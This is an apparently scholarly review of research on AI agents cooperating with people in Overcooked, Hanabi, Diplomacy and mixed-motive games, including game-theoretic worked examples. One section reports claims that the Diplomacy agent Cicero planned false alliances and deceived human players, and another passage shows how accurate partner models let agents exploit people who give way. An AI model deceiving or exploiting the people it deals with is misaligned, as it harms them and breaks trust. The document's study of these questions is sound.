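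The demonstration kitchen is a less convincing test of communication. Varied starts reduced the reported loss there by about 60%, from 138 to 54 points, much as they did in Counter Circuit. In a larger version of this kitchen, however, they barely changed the loss.

Gessler and colleagues tested only agents in these kitchens, so we don't know how well people would do. A person who saw that the recipe needed a particular ingredient might put it where their partner could see it. Another person would probably understand the hint, but an agent that has practised only with other agents may not. For now, success with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens is good evidence that an agent copes with unusual situations, but weaker evidence that it understands its partner.

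### Who does the work

A team's score also doesn't show what each player contributed. In the experiment from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, people played 20 games in Cramped Room, either with another person or with an agent trained by self-play. After exclusions, mostly meant to remove inactive participants, 18 human pairs and 23 human-agent pairs remained.

The human pairs improved steadily, but teams with the agent didn't, even though the people on those teams gradually took over more of the deliveries. The score depends on the team's total deliveries, so it stays the same if the person serves three of five soups instead of one.

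The researchers suggest that people were still learning, but that this didn't raise the score because the agent could already do most of the work. People may instead have taken over deliveries the agent would have made just as quickly. Neither the score nor a count of deliveries can show which explanation is right. That would require checking whether people wasted fewer steps or got in the agent's way less often.

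The comparison between the two kinds of team is tentative because the researchers recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and they tested only one agent in one small kitchen. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept for their software.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) proposes measuring constructive interdependence, or how much players rely on each other's actions to reach their shared goal. Two cooks depend on each other if one fills the pot and the other serves the soup, but they may score just as well if each makes whole soups alone. The researchers paired leading Overcooked agents with human proxies and with people. Interdependence was consistently low, and teams with higher scores didn't necessarily show more of it.

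Even a good partner may show low interdependence in a kitchen where two people work fastest by keeping out of each other's way. The measure is most useful alongside the score, in tasks where working together should improve performance.

### What people think of their partner

People's opinions of an agent depend only loosely on the score, and testing every version of an agent with people would be too slow, so Siu and colleagues tried to predict those opinions from how the agent behaves with other programs. They added up each participant's answers about an agent, including how predictable it was and how well the team would do in future, to get a teamwork rating of up to 35 points. The table shows how several measures correlated with this rating after the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random.

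| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Variety of the agent's moves | 0.30 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method | 0.23 |
| Score with people | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with a wide range of other agents | 0.05 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |

An agent's ability to play with many different programs did little to predict whether people would like it, even though researchers often treat this ability as a sign of a good human partner. The correlation was 0.05 and was not statistically significant.

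These numbers are less certain than a study of 241 people might suggest. Every measure in the table except the score with people comes from games between programs, so it has one value per agent. Without the random agent, there are seven values to compare, or five for the score with agents trained by the same method. One popular agent that happens to vary its moves could therefore produce much of a correlation. Such measures also can't explain why two people rate the same agent differently, which limits how high the correlations can be.

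Siu and colleagues suggest that people prefer varied moves in Hanabi because a partner who always did the same thing would play terribly. They don't expect this preference to hold everywhere. On a production line, for example, people may want a partner that repeats the same actions.

Obvious mistakes seem to lower teamwork ratings more generally. The researchers estimate that the rating falls by about 9 points for each percentage point increase in how often an agent discards a card it knows is playable. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

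Participants could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after an agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent should have known the card was unplayable. This fits the idea that people react badly to visible blunders, though the study doesn't show that removing these blunders would make people like an agent more.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* offers two questionnaires for comparing human and artificial partners. One has 14 statements about how well the partner cooperates, such as whether it makes its aims clear and behaves predictably. The other has nine statements about the feeling of being a team. The researchers tested them on 409 people, of whom 94 played Hanabi, 182 checked texts with a chatbot and 133 used a trip planner for electric cars. The trip planner group answered only the first questionnaire.

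On the first questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6, Hanabi players rated human partners 4.1 on average, a hand-written agent 3.7 and a learned agent 2.4. The test was weak because the learned agent had trained only with the hand-written one and the researchers expected it to play badly with people. Participants also found out whether their partner was human before they answered, which may have influenced the small difference between human partners and the hand-written agent but can't explain the large difference between the two agents.

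The statements about people's own contributions worked less well. Participants rated their own teamwork between 4.5 and 4.7 on average, whichever partner they had. Statements about putting the shared goal before one's own also gave poor results, probably because players in Hanabi have no separate goals to set aside. The researchers have not yet compared either questionnaire with objective measures such as scores or errors, so a good rating isn't evidence that the team performed well.

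### A checklist for three claims

An agent can raise the score without adapting to its partner, and people may prefer an agent that does neither, so claims about score, adaptation and preference each need separate evidence.

For a claim that the agent achieves a higher score:

- Did real people play, under the same rules and with a similar mix of experience for every agent?
- Did the study test several training runs of each method?
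- Did the team beat a person playing alone, the agent with an idle partner, and the best earlier methods?

For a claim that the agent adapts better:

- Does the agent act differently with different partners in the same situation?
- Does the team improve more than it does with a version of the agent that can't remember earlier play?
- Do the recordings show that the agent changed its behaviour, and not just the person?

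For a claim that people prefer the agent:

- Did each person play with more than one agent, in varied order and without knowing which was which?
- Did the researchers ask people directly which partner they would choose, and report the answer separately from the score?
- Do beginners and experienced players agree?

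## What changes when the partners' interests conflict

Overcooked and Hanabi teams share one score, but two drivers at a junction, or a buyer and a seller, do not. To conclude from success in these games that an agent will cooperate well with people whose interests differ from its own, one has to accept four claims:

1. Agents that model their partners achieve higher shared scores.
2. They do so because they predict their partners better and adapt to them.
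3. The same abilities work in mixed-motive games.
4. In those games, the abilities produce more cooperation.

In the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expect much work on human-machine interaction to concentrate on games of pure common interest. They also want research on mixed-motive games, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise there. These problems matter most for the claim about more cooperation, which can be false even if the other three claims are true.

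### What the shared scores establish

The studies with human players broadly support the claim that modelling partners raises shared scores, but there is less support for the narrower claim that explicit reasoning about a partner's mind raises them. The burger-making agent, for example, did no better with its theory-of-mind module on than off.

It is harder to show that prediction and adaptation produced the gains. Carroll and colleagues credit their agent's success to adaptation, but they base this on watching it play. They also note that teams of people and AI agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, where the advantage may come from the agents' individual skill. In Overcooked, some of the improvement with unfamiliar partners came from practice in unusual situations.

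Theory of mind is of little use in some tasks. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes a US defence research programme that built AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams. The coaches helped, but participants could do very well with little social interaction, so the coaches' ability to reason about them was largely redundant. Gurney proposes that such reasoning is useful only when the parties have different information, and that its value also depends on how complex the situation is and whether a standard solution exists. Nobody has yet tested this proposal in simulations or with people.

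### Predicting someone who may not want to be understood

Some of what an agent learns in a common-payoff game will carry over to a mixed-motive one. If it can predict that a person carrying a plate will walk to the pot, it can probably still do so when the two cooks are scored separately. But it now has to estimate what its partner wants, because the partner's payoff is no longer the same as its own. Even with a shared score, some people have private preferences, such as wanting to cook tomato soup.

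Dafoe and colleagues point out that learning what people want is difficult even when nobody has anything to hide, because people can't fully state their preferences and may not be aware of all of them. When interests conflict, people may also have a reason to misrepresent what they want.

Suppose a seller asks £12 for something. Half of the buyers can't afford more than £10 and always refuse. The other half can afford £12 and refuse only 20% of the time. After one refusal, the probability that the buyer can't afford it is

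0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

so the seller may well lower the price. If buyers find out that refusing brings the price down, those who can afford £12 will start refusing too. A refusal then tells the seller nothing, and the probability stays at 0.5. A Hanabi player can safely draw this kind of inference from a hint because their partner gains nothing by misleading them. Here, the inference gives buyers a reason to make it unreliable.

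More reasoning about the other player doesn't always help. Gurney cites simulations in which thinking about what the other side thinks of you helped in unpredictable negotiations but hurt in simpler ones. The extra reasoning also takes computing time, and an agent that reasons one level too few or too many may reach a false conclusion. The claim that the abilities carry over is therefore partly right. An agent can still learn to predict people, but its predictions will be less reliable when people gain by proving them wrong.

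### Why an accurate model can leave the human worse off

Now suppose that the agent predicts its partner perfectly. Let H be the human's policy, and let A* be the agent's best response to it. By definition, for every other policy A,

J_agent(A*, H) ≥ J_agent(A, H)

where J_agent is the agent's average payoff. In a common-payoff game, the human's average payoff is the same number, so it is also true that

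J_human(A*, H) ≥ J_human(A, H)

When the partners share a score, an agent that maximizes its own score also gives the human the highest score any agent policy could, provided its model of the human is correct and the human's policy is fixed. This guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's goodwill. A human with a fixed policy can still respond to the agent's moves, but follows the same rule for doing so whichever agent they meet.

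With separate payoffs, the first inequality still holds, but it no longer implies the second. For example, suppose an agent and a human have to agree on plan A or plan B. If both choose A, the agent gets 3 and the human gets 2. If both choose B, the agent gets 2 and the human gets 3. If they choose differently, both get 0. The agent can insist on A or accept B. If the agent insists on A, the human gives way with probability 0.8. The human always goes along with B.

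Insisting on A earns the agent 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, while accepting B earns it 2, so its best response is to insist. The human then gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, instead of the 3 they would get from B.

If only the human's payoffs change, so that A gives each player 3 and B gives each player 2, the agent makes the same calculation and again insists on A, but this time the human gains.

| The agent's choice | Agent's average | Human's average, separate interests | Human's average, shared interests |
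|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on A | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Accepts B | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the human gives way with probability p, insisting earns the agent 3p points on average, so it insists when p is above 2/3. If a poor model puts p at 0.5, the agent expects only 1.5 points from insisting and accepts B. After watching more people play, it correctly raises its estimate to 0.8 and begins to insist. The human gains 0.4 points from the better model when interests are shared, but loses 1.4 points when they conflict. In the conflict case, the agent gains 0.4 points, but the players agree in 80% of games instead of all of them, and their combined payoff falls from 5 to 4.

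A more detailed model could prevent the disagreements and still leave people worse off. Suppose p is 0.8 because four people in five always give way and the fifth never does. An agent that can tell them apart insists on A with the first group and accepts B with the others. Every pair now agrees, and the combined payoff is back to 5. The agent averages 2.8. The humans average 2.2, which is more than 1.6 but still less than 3. The people who give way get 2 each, and those who refuse get 3. This agent would score perfectly on how often it reaches agreement, even though it uses what it knows about people to take more from those who give way.

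The cause of the loss is the agent's objective, since its model is correct. Suppose the agent also values the human's payoff, with weight w, and maximises

agent's payoff + w × human's payoff

Insisting is then worth 2.4 + 1.6w and accepting B is worth 2 + 3w, where w is the weight the agent puts on the human's payoff relative to its own. The agent needs a weight of only just over 2/7, or about 0.29, to accept B. But the designer has to know the human's payoffs to write this objective. A behaviour clone may correctly predict that people give way 80% of the time without showing how much they mind.

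Whether an agent's interests conflict with a person's also depends on whether it works for that person. Dafoe and colleagues treat a person and a machine whose goals reliably match that person's as a case of pure common interest. Such a machine's interests can still conflict with those of everyone else it deals with. If it negotiates rent for its user, the landlord may not benefit from its skill at predicting landlords.

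### When people respond to being predicted

People may not keep giving way to an agent that exploits them. In the game with plans A and B, if a person gives way just under two-thirds of the time, the agent does worse on average by insisting on A than by accepting B. An agent that has learned this always accepts B, and the person gets 3. Stubbornness only works if the agent detects it, because a stubborn person would get nothing from an agent that insisted on A regardless. Good prediction can therefore benefit the person being predicted, if they can commit to a policy and the agent learns it.

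If both sides try to commit to the action that favours them, they may both lose. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. A driver who can credibly commit to going straight wins, because the other's best response is to swerve. Announcing the intention may not be enough, because the other driver can pretend not to hear or not to believe it.

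Understanding the partner doesn't change an agent's best choice in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 0.5. Suppose the agent knows its partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is worth 1.5q − 0.5 on average and defecting is worth 1.5q, so defecting is better by 0.5 whatever q is.

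Repeating the game makes the partner's policy matter. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. One partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the agent's last move. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 10 on average, and if it always defects, it earns 1.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Its best response is to cooperate. If another partner always cooperates, the agent's best response is to defect every time, in which case the agent earns 15 on average and the partner loses 5. The agent models both partners equally well, but it treats the first one better because that partner retaliates.

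Reasoning more deeply about a partner can even destroy cooperation. If both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. If each knows that the other will defect in round ten, cooperating in round nine is pointless too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues explain that cooperation unravels completely only if the players' knowledge of what the other knows goes at least as many levels deep as there are rounds. Players who look less far into each other's minds may be able to keep cooperating. (Dafoe and colleagues also cite evidence that people may contribute more to a common fund when they have to decide quickly.)

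### Messages between partners who want different things

Conflicting interests also limit what partners can tell each other. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a game in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple version with an adviser and a decision-maker.

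The adviser knows a number t, such as the ideal size of a budget. The decision-maker knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After hearing the adviser's message, the decision-maker chooses a number y. Their payoffs are

decision-maker: −(y − t)²

adviser: −(y − t − b)²

The decision-maker wants the budget y to equal t, while the adviser wants it to equal t + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Both want a larger budget when t is larger, so their interests partly agree. Sending a message doesn't directly affect either one's payoff, and the decision-maker can't check whether the message is true.

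Complete honesty isn't stable, because if the decision-maker believed every report, an adviser who saw t would report t + b and get exactly the budget they wanted. The decision-maker would then stop trusting exact reports, but could still believe a vaguer one, such as a report that says only whether t is low or high.

Suppose b is 0.1. In equilibrium, the adviser says "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 would like a budget of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so neither message is better for them. Below 0.3 they do better by saying "low", and above it by saying "high". The "high" range has to be wider because otherwise the adviser would also want to say "high" when t is just below the boundary.

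With more than two messages, the adviser divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into N intervals and reports which one contains t. The same balance has to hold at every boundary, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one before it. If the first has length d, the lengths add up to

Nd + 4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d has to be greater than zero, N intervals are possible only if

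2N(N − 1)b < 1

An equilibrium with two intervals requires a bias b below 1/4, and one with three requires b below 1/12. When b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which the messages carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them. The table shows the largest possible number of intervals for several biases, and the decision-maker's average squared error in the equilibrium with that many intervals.

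| Bias b | Most intervals | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

The decision-maker in this game already knows the adviser's bias exactly and interprets every message correctly, so better theory of mind can't recover the missing information. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint doesn't know their partner's convention, but can learn it by playing with that partner more. In the adviser's game, the information is missing because the adviser would mislead a decision-maker who trusted precise messages.

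Both players would be better off if the adviser could credibly commit to telling the truth. At a bias of 0.1, this commitment would reduce the adviser's own average loss from 0.041 to 0.010.

The limit applies to a single free message that nobody can check. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of later work, describes several ways around it. Two advisers with small biases can sometimes keep each other honest. An adviser with several projects may be believed about which one needs the most money, even when nobody would believe their figure for any of them. Further rounds of conversation or a mediator can also make new equilibria possible.

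Evidence that people can withhold but not forge works differently. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods, and all of them want buyers to think it is high. The seller with the best goods will provide proof. Buyers then assume that anyone who stays silent does not have the best goods, so the second-best seller provides proof too, and so on.

Shared interests don't guarantee communication. Sobel notes that babbling remains a possible equilibrium even when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. A sender who expects to be ignored has no reason to say anything informative, which gives the receiver no reason to listen. Partners who agree on everything still need a shared understanding of what their messages mean, which self-play agents lack with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi.

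### The case for transfer

Many mixed-motive games contain a coordination problem of this kind, and skills from common-payoff games should help with it. Situations with no common interest are rare. There are 144 different games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players have some common interest in the great majority of them.

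Cooperation can fail simply because one side misreads the other. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, two researchers each choose between two problems to work on. One strictly prefers the first problem and will choose it whatever happens. The other is happy with either, as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know the other's preference, he or she may pick the second problem, and both lose. Knowing it, the flexible researcher chooses the first problem, and both get their best outcome. An agent could learn such a preference by inferring its partner's goals from behaviour, and in this example neither side has a reason to resist being understood.

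The Stag Hunt is a harder case. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, hunting the stag together pays 1 each. Hunting hare pays 0, and a player who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, joining them is worth

q − 1.2(1 − q) = 2.2q − 1.2

which is positive when q is above 6/11, or about 0.55. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to hunt hare will do so as well, and a chance to cooperate is lost. If it learns that q is really 0.7, it hunts stag. Its own average rises from 0 to 0.34, and its partner's rises from −0.84 to 0.7.

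A correct model can have the opposite effect when the partner is less dependable. If q is 0.4, the agent protects itself by hunting hare, and its partner averages −0.48. If the agent had wrongly believed its partner was reliable, it would have hunted stag, and the partner would have averaged 0.4. Even in a game where both players prefer the same outcome, accurate prediction supports cooperation only with partners who are already fairly likely to cooperate.

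Talking first may help by raising q, the probability that the partner hunts stag. Dafoe and colleagues argue that a player who says "stag" and is believed has every reason to hunt stag, because the partner will. Sobel's survey cites the economist Robert Aumann's argument that talk alone can't be relied on to bring about the better equilibrium. For example, suppose the payoffs change slightly, so that a player hunting hare earns 0.5 when the other hunts stag, perhaps because more hares are left. Someone who plans to hunt hare would then also say "stag", so the message no longer distinguishes the two plans. The message's credibility therefore depends on payoffs that would hardly matter if both players were certain to hunt stag.

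Agents may also need to learn which of several workable arrangements a group has already adopted, such as which side of the road to drive on or who goes first at a narrow bridge. Carroll and colleagues describe an approach by Lerer and Peysakhovich for games in which players' payoffs differ. It combines self-play with imitation of the group, so that the agent learns to follow the group's equilibrium. Agents that learn conventions from human play in Hanabi do something similar. The approach should transfer well where people have settled on a stable arrangement, although that arrangement may favour some of them over others.

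Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities that support cooperation: understanding other agents, communication, commitment, and institutions such as norms and laws. Their definition of understanding includes behaviour that suits other agents without explicit reasoning about them, so it covers agents that learn to adapt by practising with many partners. Each of the other three capabilities can solve problems that understanding alone can't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one player could make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player would then earn 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so both would cooperate.

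Dafoe and colleagues also warn that the same abilities can serve coercion. Knowing someone's weaknesses makes it easier to threaten them, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Cooperation between two parties can also harm a third, as when firms collude to keep prices high. They still suggest that large and widely shared improvements in these abilities would do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone gets them, while gains in cooperative skill add up.

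That argument depends on both sides improving. A company's agent might learn from millions of negotiations how far it can push customers, while each customer meets the agent only a few times. Nothing then offsets the company's advantage unless customers have capable agents of their own, or rules limit what the company's agent may do with its predictions.

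## Results from mixed-motive games played with people

Overcooked gives the whole team one score. When the partners have separate payoffs, there are three numbers to report: the agent's payoff, the human's payoff, and their sum. In the game with plans A and B, better prediction raised the agent's payoff but lowered the human's payoff and the sum, so reporting only the agent's payoff would have made the change look like an improvement.

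Much of the evidence from games with people comes from the board game Diplomacy. Diplomacy agents are a useful comparison because some use the same kind of human-regularised search as piKL3, the Hanabi agent that looks for good moves while staying close to human habits.

### How Diplomacy mixes shared and opposed interests

Seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 of these centres wins. If nobody does, the game ends in a draw and the players divide the score. In the studies of agents described here, a player with C centres usually receives

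score = C² / (the sum of C² over all players)

If four players finish with 14, 10, 6 and 4 centres, they score about 56%, 29%, 10% and 5%.

All players write their orders at the same time and then reveal them. A unit can hold its position, move, help an army cross water or support another unit, including another player's. Two players working together can therefore take a province that neither could take alone. But only one player can win outright, so alliances tend to break down. In the full game, players negotiate between turns, while in the "no-press" version they can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

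Scores in Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so the average across the seven players is 14.3%. Two allies can both gain, but only if the combined score of the other five falls. Results from Diplomacy can therefore show whether predicting people helps an agent, and perhaps its allies, but not whether it leaves everyone better off.

### Self-play among human-like players

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried the method on a zero-sum, two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players of this version, DORA averaged 87% of the available score, or 78% after a correction for luck.

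In the seven-player game, the same method produced an agent that did well only when it played with certain other agents. The researchers had one agent play against six copies of another and measured the single agent's share of the score. No people took part in these games. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The third agent in the table started with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but during its training games it drew its candidate orders from the original human-trained network.

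| Single agent | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six self-play agents that began from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Self-play from human games | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA scored below average among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did even worse among DORAs, scoring almost nothing. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did poorly when each played alone with six copies of the other, scoring between 3% and 8%.

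If two players agree to attack a third, one has to attack and the other has to support that exact move. Either player can take either role, but the plan fails if both attack or both support. This resembles the clash of conventions in Hanabi.

Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker network that imitates human games, DORA scored 22.8%, well above average. Its low score among SearchBots therefore doesn't mean that self-play is useless among human-like players. DORA seems to have been skilful enough to beat weak players whose habits it didn't share, but not to beat strong ones.

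### Predicting strong human players

An agent meant to cooperate with good players needs a model that plays as well as they do, and clones of human play are usually weaker. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adapting human-regularised search to Diplomacy. All seven players move at the same time, so the value of an order depends on what the other six do. The program therefore repeatedly adjusts their choices to one another, and penalises each player for departing from what a clone of human play would do.

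With a fairly strong penalty, the search predicted human orders as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six clones. A weaker penalty made the player stronger but less human-like, though it still beat ordinary search on both score and accuracy. Self-play agents were much worse at predicting human orders. DORA's most probable order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the agent that started from human games.

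These results show that one model can be both strong and human-like, as a good partner model needs to be. Jacob and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and the agent's own score, again without human players, so their results don't show how people would fare in games with the agent.

### The tournament without talking

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then trained an agent, Diplodocus, with this kind of search. Diplodocus assumes that other players differ in how closely they follow human habits. On each pass of its search, it draws a value of λ, the strength of the pull towards the clone, for every player. As in Hanabi, a simulated player with a lower λ plays better but less like a person, so the mixture prepares the agent for opponents who find good moves and for those who overlook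 them. The agent chooses its own moves with a very low λ, so it can pick the best reply while still expecting fairly human behaviour from others.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Diplodocus-High had trained with simulated players that stayed closer to human habits than Diplodocus-Low's did. The researchers also entered DORA and BRBot, an agent that had learned a best response to the plain clone. Each agent played 50 games as the only program at a table with six people. The players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid them an hourly wage instead of prize money.

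The table gives each agent's average share. The last column is calculated from that share, because the rest goes to the six people playing with the agent.

| Agent | Agent's average share | Average share per person |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 12.2% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 12.3% |
| BRBot | 23% | 12.8% |
| DORA | 13% | 14.5% |

The agents trained with models of human play scored far higher than DORA, the pure self-play agent, which fits the findings in Hanabi and Overcooked. In those games the human partner gained along with the agent, but here the human players did best in games with DORA. All players' scores added up to 100% whichever agent played, so the total can't be used to measure the value of partner modelling. The averages also can't show whether people who allied with Diplodocus gained while their rivals lost.

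Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games, under a rating system that accounts for opponents' strength. However, each agent's share has a standard error of three or four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or clearly distinguish it from BRBot.

The second comparison matters because it comes closest to changing only the partner model. BRBot was trained in the same way as Diplodocus, except that its simulated opponents always imitated the clone while BRBot tried to maximise its score. With its richer model of other players, Diplodocus scored three or four points higher than BRBot in the tournament, but chance could easily produce a larger gap. In games between programs, its advantage was about ten points, far outside the margin of error. But five of the eight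 programs in that test pool used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, so the test probably favoured it.

The researchers also asked three expert players to review anonymised games by each agent and say which one they would most like to cooperate with. All three chose a version of Diplodocus, two preferring Low and one High, but they disagreed about how well each version played. One found High unpleasantly selfish, while another praised its willingness to let weak allies survive. The expert who preferred High thought Low played very weakly, while the other two thought Low was the strongest agent in the tournament.

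Their comments on the weaker agents are more informative. One expert thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and failed to account for revenge. In one game, it kept predicting that Russia would not attack. The same expert said BRBot signalled friendship to every player at once, so none of them learned anything from the signal. Similarly, in the adviser's game, a message carries no information if the sender would send it in any case.

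Self-interest also affected these preferences. One expert liked Diplodocus-Low partly because its reasons for switching alliances were predictable and might be exploitable. The same expert would have loved to play a game with DORA because that would raise the chances of winning outright. In a mixed-motive game, someone may want to play with an agent because it is a good ally or because it is easy to beat, so a question about preferred partners needs to distinguish these reasons.

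Diplodocus models people in general but doesn't appear to model each opponent individually. Its search uses the same mixture of simulated players from the second turn to the end of the game. One of the three experts noticed that High often kept proposing an alliance after the other player had declined it, and frequently tried to side with a player who was attacking it, as one might expect from such an agent.

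### Cicero's record with people

In the full game, players can also say what they intend. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a planning program with a language model that negotiates in ordinary English. Unlike Diplodocus, Cicero infers particular players' beliefs and intentions from what they say, then writes messages that serve its own plans.

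Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. If one agent and six people split a game's score and the agent gets exactly twice as much as each person, it receives 25% and they receive 12.5% each. As in the silent tournament, the agent's success meant below-average scores for the people it played with.

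Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of this success came from communication. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew some of their opponents were programs. Turns lasted ten minutes, and a game usually ended after 14 rounds of moves.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games on average if all players were equally skilled. Twenty wins is still a strong result, but less one-sided than it sounds. Cicero averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres to 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 to 3.9). Cicero may also have benefited from playing alongside copies of itself, because they all predicted the same style of play.

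To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and logged Cicero's plans too. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts with people. Cicero was also harder to influence than people were, and changed its plans in response to 8.6% of people's attempts.

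A separate experiment, in which Cicero played only against copies of itself, suggests that talking contributed little to its results. In 180 games, three of the seven copies could exchange messages and the other four could not. Copies that sent sensible messages about moves gained an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Talk may matter more with people, who have more to learn from it. But neither set of games with people included a version of Cicero that couldn't infer intentions, so its victories don't show that inferring them helped.

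Judging by the reported counts, people also labelled 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. By the end of a game they could usually tell which players were programs, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that they lied to Cicero more because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, this is the weakness described in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partner who never retaliates is treated worse.

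### Did Cicero deceive people?

Meta trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" and not to betray its allies. A later review by Park and colleagues disputed that it behaved this way. Live Science's *'Master of deception'* reports that they called Cicero an expert liar and accused it of premeditated deception because it had planned false alliances that left other players open to attack. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that Meta flagged none of these incidents in its original article.

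The people in the 24 games were suspicious too, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their judgement was poor, since the senders had labelled only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies.

However, an automatic check by Wongkamjan and colleagues found broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. They trained a program to pick out promised moves in messages and compare them with the orders that followed. The program isn't very reliable, as about half of the messages it flagged weren't broken promises. It also looked only for specific moves, so it would miss a case in which Cicero proposed a lasting alliance and attacked two turns later, which is close to what Park and colleagues describe.

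Part of the dispute is about what counts as deception. Cicero's language model writes messages to fit a set of planned moves. Suppose Cicero plans to move to Sweden and tells England so, then finds a better move and doesn't mention the change. The statement was true when Cicero made it, so by a narrow definition Cicero didn't lie. But England may have sent support because of the message, and Wongkamjan and colleagues count such cases as deception because they change what the listener believes.

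Training a program to describe its current plan accurately doesn't make its promises dependable, because a promise has to limit what the program does later. A Hanabi agent never faces this problem, since it can't gain at its partner's expense by changing its mind after a hint. In Diplomacy, a sincere message from an agent that replans every turn may harm a human ally as much as a lie would. The low rate of detected broken promises is evidence against the idea that Cicero deceived people constantly, but it can't rule out the planned betrayals that Park and colleagues report.

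### When both players can gain

Two-player games with separate payoffs are a better test of whether an agent's success helps its partner, because both players can do well at once. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) paired people with a learning program called S# in several repeated games of this kind. S# switches between ready-made strategies according to the payoffs they earn, and it can exchange simple messages with its partner. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect the payoffs or commit either player to anything.

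When S# could send messages, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. An earlier version that couldn't send messages often failed to establish cooperation with people. The study measured both payoffs and how often both players cooperated, so it comes much closer than Diplomacy to measuring all three outcomes. But the study is weaker evidence for partner modelling, because S# relies mainly on signals and on what its strategies have earned, rather than on a detailed model of its partner's beliefs.

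In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, McKee and colleagues used a two-player game called Coins to study people's opinions of their partners. Each player has a colour and earns 1 point for any coin they collect. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the players' combined score falls by 1.

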